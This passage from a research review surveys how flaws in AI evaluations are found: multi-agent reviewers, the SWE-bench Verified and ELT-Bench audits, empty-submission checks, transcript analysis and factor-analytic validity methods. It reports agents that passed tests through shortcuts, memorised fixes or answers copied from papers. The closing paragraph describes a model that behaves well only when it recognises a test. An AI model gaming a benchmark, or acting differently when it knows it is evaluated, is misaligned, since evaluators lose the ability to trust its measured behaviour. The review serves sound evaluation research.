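The left side is how many times as bad a missed flaw is as a false alarm. Δ*F* and Δ*H* are the team's increases in the false alarm rate and the detection rate, and *p* is again the share of points with a flaw. On Haiku, Δ*F* / Δ*H* is about 0.22, so if 2% of points have a flaw, a missed flaw has to be more than about 0.22 × 49, or 11, times as bad as a false alarm.

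| Share of points with a flaw | Qwen3.5 9B | Qwen3.5 27B | Claude Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 37% | 1.3 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| 5% | 15 | 13 | 4 |
| 2% | 38 | 34 | 11 |
| 1% | 77 | 68 | 22 |

These figures are rough. For Qwen3.5 27B at 2%, the break-even point could be anywhere from 10 to 134 false alarms. Sonnet isn't in the table because its team caught no more defects than its single agent.

In a review of a test for dangerous capabilities, a miss could easily be worse than 38 false alarms. But that would justify a team only if the alternative were a single call. With flaws at 2% of points, Liu tried counting a miss as equal to anywhere from 1 to 200 false alarms, and the team never had the lowest expected loss. Requiring two flags out of three was best up to a threshold of between 15 and 55 false alarms per miss, depending on the model, and accepting any flag was best above it.

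### Recall and precision

Other studies measure *recall*, the detection rate, and *precision*, the share of complaints that are correct. Precision depends on how common flaws are, so it can't replace a false alarm rate measured on sound material. On Haiku, if 2% of points were flawed, 42% of the team's complaints would be correct, compared with 56% for a single call and 87% for points flagged in at least two of three runs.

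In *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?*, He, Gu and colleagues (2026) planted 15 types of error in Chinese financial documents and asked models to look either for every type at once or for one type per query. When the models got the whole document and a few examples, searching for one type at a time raised average recall from 28.5% to 36.7% but cut precision from 36.9% to 15.8%. Searching this way also took more queries, and the researchers didn't test the all-at-once approach with the same number.

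The results for documents split into chunks are weak evidence that chunking changes the effect. They seem to show the opposite of the whole-document results, with higher precision and lower recall when the model looked for one type at a time, but this conflicts with the paper's conclusion that looking for every type at once consistently gave the better combined score. If the two column headings for chunks were accidentally swapped, correcting them would make the table agree with the text and give chunks the same pattern as whole documents.

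A task closer to auditing an evaluation is checking whether a research paper's code does what the paper describes. *Dude* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) divides this task among AI agents. Some start from a claim in the paper and look for the matching code, while others start from the code and look for a description in the paper. The second direction matters because someone who starts from the paper can easily miss a step it never mentions, such as a scoring rule in an AI evaluation.

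All of these results are for the same model, GPT-5.4:

| Arrangement | Recall | Precision | Tokens (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 58.7% | 91.5% | 0.71 |
| Single agent, told to check both directions | 64.1% | 84.3% | 0.75 |
| Team without extra checks | 75.0% | 74.2% | 1.04 |
| Agents that debate | 59.8% | 93.2% | 1.28 |
| Dude | 80.4% | 93.7% | 0.76 |

The plain team found more discrepancies, but many of its complaints were wrong or trivial. Some agents read too much into a vague sentence and then objected that the code did something else, so Dude has one agent clarify what the paper says. Others reported details that no reader of the paper would need, so Dude filters out code that is unimportant to that paper. For example, code that stores a model's numbers less precisely matters in a paper about compressing models, but may be irrelevant in one about a new architecture.

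Removing the filter raised recall by only 1.1 points and lowered precision by 19.4 points. In a further test on 20 recent papers, the single agent reported 29 valid discrepancies and 3 invalid ones, the plain team reported 46 valid and 21 invalid, and Dude reported 45 valid and 3 invalid. This is good evidence for a well-designed team, especially as Dude used only 7% more tokens than the single agent in the main test. But the experiment didn't include a single agent run several times with the same filter, which might have done as well.

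### Do roles help?

The cleanest way to test roles is to keep the number of agents fixed and change only their instructions. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) did this in *MARS*, where one agent answers a question, others review the answer, and another decides whether to send it back for revision. In one version, the reviewers had personas, such as conservative or aggressive. Across five models and three sets of questions, personas lowered accuracy in 11 of the 15 comparisons, raised it in three and made no difference in one. On average, accuracy fell by about one point. Most of the individual differences are small enough to be chance, but the results show no sign of a general benefit.

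One reason may be that aggressive reviewers criticized correct answers and the deciding agent sometimes accepted the criticism. The experiment measured whether the final answers were right, not whether reviewers found flaws in a document. Most of its personas also described temperaments. An AI agent that had to produce something, as human reviewers did in perspective-based reading, might do better than one told to be aggressive.

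Sahu, Larochelle and colleagues (2025) got a more favourable result in *ReviewerToo*. They had AI reviewers recommend whether to accept 1,963 papers submitted to a machine learning conference, and compared the recommendations with the real decisions. A default reviewer matched the decision 70.6% of the time. A "metareviewer" agent that combined the reviews from all the personas matched it 81.8% of the time, close to the average human's 83.9%.

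By itself, even the most accurate persona, the theorist, was barely better than the default reviewer, with 71.9% accuracy. The critical persona's accuracy was 53.6%, slightly below the 54.5% that rejecting every paper would have scored. A simple majority vote among all the reviewers reached 75.1%, so much of the improvement came from the metareviewer, which also checked the reviewers' factual claims. The main results don't include a panel of repeated default reviews, so we can't tell from them whether using different personas helped beyond the effect of the extra calls.

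*DIAGPaper* (Zou, Ansari and colleagues, 2026) divided the review of a research paper by criterion, such as whether its datasets are representative. An "author" agent then argued against each complaint, and the system dropped those that held up badly. On papers whose human reviews had been checked by area chairs, the system scored 50.2 on a measure that combines precision and recall, compared with 46.2 for GPT-4o alone. Without the author agent, it scored 45.2. The system probably also ran on GPT-4o. If so, dividing the review by criterion improved the score only when the complaints were then filtered.

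DIAGPaper didn't have an equal-call baseline either. On one paper, its 12 reviewer agents made 36 complaints, and the author agent could argue over each for up to three rounds. The system also tended to be too strict, for example by demanding large extra experiments. An evaluation's makers could waste a lot of time on requests like that.

Using a different model may change a review more than using a different role. Tanveer (2026), in *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, had a Gemini model solve 100 olympiad mathematics problems, then had either the same model or one from another family review the answers. The Gemini model rejected 85% of its wrong answers, but also 35% of its correct ones. The other model rejected 56% of the wrong answers and 2% of the correct ones. Part of that difference arose because 16% of the other model's reviews were unreadable and Tanveer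 counted them as acceptances. BenchGuard also found more issues by pooling five models, but it compared five calls with one.

### How close are these tasks to a validity review?

Finding a defect that has been explained away in a credit memo is somewhat like finding a validity flaw. In both tasks, the reviewer has to compare distant passages and resist a plausible justification. Checking a paper against its code is even more like finding a validity flaw, and it is a necessary part of auditing an evaluation.

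But Liu's agents knew which six requirements to check, and each defect contradicted something else in the memo. Many validity flaws aren't contradictions, and dividing the questions could make them harder to find. For example, if one agent judges only BBQ's items and another judges only its scoring, both could correctly report that their part is fine.

Liu's agents could see the whole memo. A large evaluation suite may not fit into one call, so the organizer may have to divide the reading whether or not that improves detection. Liu's experiment deliberately excluded this case, as well as teams whose agents have different tools.

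Two agents running on the same model have the same training even if their roles differ, but a role can still direct an agent's attention to something it would otherwise skip, as starting from the code did in Dude. Researchers could test whether this works for validity flaws by giving three agents different reading scenarios, running a general reviewer three times on the same suites, and putting both sets of complaints through the same filter.

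## Which flaws appear only when the evaluation is run?

Someone who only reads an evaluation suite has to guess how models will answer and how the scorer will grade their answers. Running the suite replaces some of that guesswork with evidence and can reveal flaws in tasks that careful readers have already approved.

### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench is a set of programming tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. In each task, an AI agent gets a project's code and a description of a problem, and has to edit the code to fix the problem. Hidden tests then check the edit. Some should fail before the edit and pass afterwards, while others should pass both times, to show that the edit hasn't broken anything else.

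The projects' developers wrote these tests to check their own fixes, so the tests sometimes require details that nobody else could guess. In one task, a user complains that the scikit-learn library ignores a setting called "copy". To pass, the agent's code has to issue a warning in the exact words the developers chose in a discussion the agent can't see.

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes an attempt to filter out such tasks. OpenAI had 93 Python developers who had passed an entry test review 1,699 tasks. Three developers independently rated each task from 0 to 3 on how unclear its description was and on how likely its tests were to reject valid solutions. OpenAI removed any task that received even one rating of 2 or 3 or had another major problem. The developers flagged 38.3% of the tasks for unclear descriptions and 61.1% for unfair tests, and the filter removed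 68.3% in total. OpenAI then chose 500 of the remaining 540 or so, keeping as many of the hardest as possible.

GPT-4o scored 16% on the original benchmark and 33.2% on the new one. The new benchmark had a larger share of easy tasks, but scores also rose among tasks of similar estimated difficulty, which suggests that the filter had removed impossible tasks.

The filter still missed many flaws, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were to blame. It selected 138 tasks that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one, and another team checked any flaw they reported. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of these tasks, or about 82:

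- **Tests that were too narrow (35.5% of the 138)** rejected working solutions over details of how the agent had written them. One set of tests looks for a function called "get_annotation", a name that the task description never mentions.
- **Tests that were too wide (18.8%)** checked for things the description didn't ask for. In one task, the original fix solved three problems and the tests cover all three, but the description mentions only one.
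- **Other flaws (5.1%)** fitted neither group.

These 82 tasks make up 16.4% of the benchmark, so an agent that solved none of them could score at most 83.6%. Most of the apparent room for improvement above 80.9% may not have existed.

The 2024 reviewers were thorough. They removed about 1,160 tasks and, if flaws were equally common among all of the roughly 540 that passed the filter, let through about 88 flawed ones. They would then have missed only 7% of the flawed tasks if every removal was justified, or 13% if half were unnecessary. But flaws were so common in the original benchmark that about one in six of the remaining tasks was still flawed. The 2026 auditors had an advantage because they could see which tasks a strong model kept failing.

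Some models passed the unfair tests. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, which added 6.2 percentage points to its score. One of these tasks requires a parameter called "edit_only" that isn't in the task description. GPT-5.2's reasoning included the detail that the Django project had added this parameter around version 4.1.

OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about every task to see what they remembered from training. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of a task's description and the exact fix when given only the task's identifier. GPT-5 had the correct fixes and might have revealed part of them in its questions, so another AI model checked the strongest cases for leaks. All the models could reproduce something from at least some tasks, but OpenAI doesn't say how many tasks were affected. It has stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, and Epoch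 AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

An audit of failed tasks will mostly find flaws that lower scores. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier research in which agents passed 5.2% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified without producing a correct fix, and reviewers can find such cases only by examining the passed tasks.

### ELT-Bench before and after repair

ELT-Bench tests whether agents can build data pipelines, which extract records from sources, load them into a database and transform them into tables for analysis. Its 100 tasks call for 203 tables. In the original study, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 3.5 got 1% of the tables right. In *ELT-Bench-Verified*, Zanoli, Giovannini and colleagues (2026) reran the agent with the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5, and it got 22.66% right. They suspected that the benchmark caused some of the remaining failures.

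The scorer compares each column of a table with the answer key. Zanoli and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 investigate 660 mismatched columns by looking for a database query that would reproduce the key exactly. Claude ran each query to check it, and reproduced the key for 630 columns. A data engineer then read all the reports and attributed 442 mismatches to the agent and 218 (33.0%) to the benchmark. Of the 81 failed tasks in the audit, 67 contained at least one benchmark error.

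In 156 of the 218 cases, the scorer had rejected a correct answer. One task asks for the growth rate of each country's economy. The agent gave 0.0441 for Aruba and the key had 4.41, which is the same figure as a percentage, so the scorer marked the whole column wrong. Another 32 cases came from ambiguous descriptions. In the last 30, no reasonable query could reproduce the key. One of these columns is supposed to mark posts by "the most influential user", but the key fits only if that phrase means any user with a reputation score of exactly 995, which ranks 306th.

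Zanoli and colleagues changed the scorer to accept equivalent formats and removed the 30 unreproducible columns. They had hoped to correct those columns, but when three engineers independently worked out the values, pairs of engineers agreed on an average of only 57.8% of the columns. They kept the ambiguous descriptions because, they reasoned, agents should be able to cope with them.

| Version of the benchmark | Tables correct (of 203) | Score |
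|---|---|---|
| Original | 46 | 22.66% |
| New scorer only | 61 | 30.05% |
| Bad columns removed only | 50 | 24.63% |
| Both repairs | 66 | 32.51% |

The repairs also raised a second agent's score, from 20.20% to 32.51%, so they weren't tailored to the agent whose failures the team had studied. The repaired scores may still be too low. Three engineers who didn't know the scorers' verdicts reviewed 15 columns that both the old and new scorers had rejected, and judged at least seven correct.

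### Submitting nothing

A cheap way to test a scorer is to give it an empty answer to every task and look at any that pass. This check would have exposed the 38% that τ-bench's airline tasks give to an agent that does nothing. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) turns this check into a rule, under which nobody should use a metric as a headline result unless

score of the empty submission + ε ≤ score of a real agent, with ε > 0.

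Applying the rule exposed two faulty metrics in a project where an agent moves database code from Oracle to PostgreSQL. One metric compared the results of running the old and new code, and counted two empty results as a perfect match. Oracle produced empty results for 11 of the first 20 pieces of code, so an empty submission scored well. It beat the real agent on every headline metric published up to that point.

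The rule is too lenient if ε can be tiny, since it would accept a metric that gives an empty submission 34% and a real agent 35%. Readers need to see both scores. On τ-bench's retail tasks, *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) found that an empty submission passes 5 of 115, because those tasks require neither a database change nor an answer. An empty-submission score of 4% matters much less than one of 38%, although neither is evidence of ability.

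Reviewers can also give the scorer a correct solution and a copy with a small error. *The Double Measurement Confound* replayed a successful τ-bench run, then changed one database entry in one copy and the required answer in another. The scorer passed the original and failed both copies. This is some evidence that the scorer detects wrong actions, even though it passes some agents that take no action.

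The agent's tools need testing too. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026) describes a fault in MedAgentBench, which uses simulated medical records. When an agent tries to change a record, it gets a reply that the change went through, but the record stays the same, and the scorer grades the message instead of the record. A reviewer who reads the tool's description would expect the record to change, but could find the fault by making one change and then opening the record.

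### Reading transcripts

Transcripts can show whether an agent passed or failed for the reason the score suggests. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) advise reviewers to decide what they want to learn before they start, because this determines how much evidence they need. A reviewer who wants to know whether an agent ever deletes a database mainly needs to avoid missing a case, while one who wants to estimate how often a benchmark's verdicts are wrong needs a representative sample.

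Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, sampled 150 runs that five benchmarks had marked as failures. Before diagnosing an agent's mistake, they asked whether the agent had completed the task and whether the task was possible. Two AI models from different companies labelled every run. Two groups of people then labelled the 74 runs on which the models disagreed and 30 on which the models agreed.

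The benchmarks were wrong about 23 of the 150 runs, or 15.3% (95% confidence interval 10.4% to 22.0%). In 16 cases the scorer rejected a successful run, and in the other seven the task was broken. One broken task was to give the battery level of a virtual computer that had no battery. WebArena was wrong about five of its 23 runs and WorkArena about none of its 24, but a sample that small is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 12% for WorkArena.

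Kirgis and colleagues read transcripts from τ-bench's airline tasks and found that errors and ambiguities in the tasks had caused leading agents' *pass^5*, the share of tasks that an agent completes in all five attempts, to be underestimated by nearly 50%. Small faults have a large effect on this measure. If the simulated customer makes a mistake that ruins one attempt in ten, a perfect agent will complete all five only 0.9<sup>5</sup>, or 59%, of the time. The same tasks also reward an agent that does nothing, so the benchmark can overestimate useless agents as well as underestimate good ones.

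When an agent passes a test, a reviewer has to find out whether it needed the tested ability to do so. In *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) had an AI judge examine 2,385 runs from 15 benchmarks. To call a score misleading, the judge normally had to establish that the test had exposed a shortcut, that the agent had used it, and that the scorer had given credit for the result. A score therefore didn't count as misleading if the agent had opened a hidden file but not used its contents. Full marks for an empty submission were still treated as misleading, even though the agent had done nothing to exploit the scorer.

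On Frontier Science, a set of research problems, the judge found misleading scores in 331 of 494 passing runs (67.0%). In most of these, the agent had found the paper behind the problem and copied its answer. Runs that closely matched the paper scored 0.850 on average, and the rest scored 0.403. In a sample of 53 runs that people had also labelled, the judge missed 9 of the 38 copied answers and wrongly flagged 2 of the 12 genuine derivations, so the true share of misleading scores may be higher.

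Searching for a paper can be a legitimate way to answer a question. The copied answers support the claim that these agents can find scientific results, though they undermine the claim that the agents can work them out for themselves. The judge found no misleading scores in five of the sets it examined. Several other sets contained only runs that had already looked suspicious, so the percentages for those sets don't apply to the whole benchmark.

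Some shortcuts are hard to recognize even in a full transcript. Shao and colleagues demonstrated one on a test that asks programs to infer from data which variables cause which. The software that generated the data always listed causes before their effects. Considering only earlier variables as possible causes raised a program's score from 0.018 to 0.639. The program looked like an ordinary solution, so a reviewer would have to compare it with the way the test generates its data to notice the shortcut.

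### Items that strong models get wrong

No one can read every transcript from a large suite, but patterns in the scores can show reviewers where to look. Truong and colleagues begin with the common practice of summarizing a model by its average score. If that score captures everything the test reveals about a model's ability, the chance that model *i* gets item *j* right is

1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−(θ<sub>*i*</sub> − *z*<sub>*j*</sub>)</sup>),

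where θ<sub>*i*</sub> is the model's ability and *z*<sub>*j*</sub> is the item's difficulty. More able models are then more likely to get every item right, so models that succeed on one item should also tend to succeed on the others. If an item shows the opposite pattern, its answer key may be wrong, with the best models losing points for correct answers.

Truong and colleagues ranked the items in nine benchmarks by how poorly each one correlated with the rest, and experts reviewed the 50 most suspicious items in each benchmark. In the best case, 42 of the 50 had real flaws, a precision of 84%. In one flawed item from the safety benchmark AIR-Bench 2024, models were asked to write a story about a scheming "South Asian bird tech entrepreneur", where "bird" is slang for a woman. Models that missed the slang and wrote about actual birds scored higher than models that understood it.

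The method works best with results from 60 to 80 models made by at least ten organizations, which a new or private suite is unlikely to have. None of the statistics found every known flaw in GSM8K. An item can also correlate poorly with the others because it tests a different ability, so an expert still has to decide whether it is faulty.

AI models can help with that step. Truong and colleagues gave OpenAI's o1 the first 100 GSM8K questions, with the answer key and sample responses. Of the questions o1 called invalid, 98% were invalid.

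### Separating abilities from model size

Statistics can also help reviewers examine the construct itself. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, starts from factor analysis. In its basic form,

*x* = *Lf* + *e*,

where *x* is a model's scores on several tests and *f* is its abilities. *L* contains the *loadings*, which describe how strongly each test depends on each ability, and *e* covers whatever is peculiar to one test, such as confusing instructions. Two tests of reasoning should both have high loadings on the same ability (convergent validity), and a test of something else should have a lower one (discriminant validity).

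Larger language models do better at almost everything, so what looks like an ability in a factor analysis can actually be model size. Kearns analyzed the scores of 4,395 models on 19 multiple-choice tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult puzzles and reasoning problems. Ordinary factor analysis produced one factor that accounted for 72% of the variation the tasks shared, and this factor was moderately related to model size (*R*<sup>2</sup> = 0.47).

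Kearns's alternative, the *structured capabilities model*, includes size as an influence on each ability:

*f* = *w* log *n* + *u*.

Here *n* is the model's number of parameters, *w* is how much each ability depends on size, and *u* is the part of each ability that size doesn't explain. Kearns also transformed the scores to allow for lucky guesses and for the S-shaped curve that scores tend to follow as models grow.

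Three main factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14% of the common variation. Counting and simple parsing depended mostly on a factor that improves even in fairly small models. Sarcasm and common-sense judgements depended on one that improves later, and multi-step problems depended on one found mainly in the largest models.

Kearns concludes that including model size showed that the single dominant factor was an illusion. The results suggest that the single factor disappeared mostly because the scores were transformed, since a version with the transformation but without size also had three main factors, at 41%, 37% and 14%. All three factors in the full analysis still rise with size. That isn't necessarily a fault, because larger AI models may really be better at reasoning, but it means the analysis hasn't produced measures of ability that are independent of size.

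Kearns also tested whether the estimated abilities could predict the highest scores on a task left out of the analysis. The average squared error was 1.156, compared with 1.473 for an earlier method that doesn't separate abilities from the quirks of individual tests. The difference wasn't statistically significant (*p* = .637), and about 70% of it came from one of the 19 tasks. The model is useful for stating and testing ideas about constructs, but this result is weak evidence that its constructs are the right ones.

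### When every test has the same flaw

Kearns's model can treat a quirk of one task as error, but it can't do this for a quirk that all 19 tasks share. If some AI models are better at multiple-choice questions, this skill will raise their scores on every task, and the analysis may count it as part of an ability.

Suppose that reasoning accounts for 20% of the variation in scores on each of two tests, skill with the format for 60%, and chance for the rest. If reasoning and format skill are unrelated, the tests will correlate at 0.8, and three quarters of that correlation will come from format skill. The correlation would also be 0.8 if the percentages for reasoning and format skill were swapped. Nobody could distinguish these cases using only the two sets of scores. Item statistics have the same weakness, because a scorer that rewards confident language on every item can make all the items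 agree.

Using tests with different formats helps, as Campbell and Fiske recommended for tests of people, but the tests may still share a flaw unrelated to format. A model that behaves well only when it recognizes a test could do well on multiple-choice questions, long conversations and agent tasks, as long as it recognizes all of them. Its scores would then agree across different methods, which normally counts as evidence of validity. To find the flaw, a reviewer would have to suspect that the model behaves well because it recognizes the tests, and then find a way to observe it when it doesn't recognize one.
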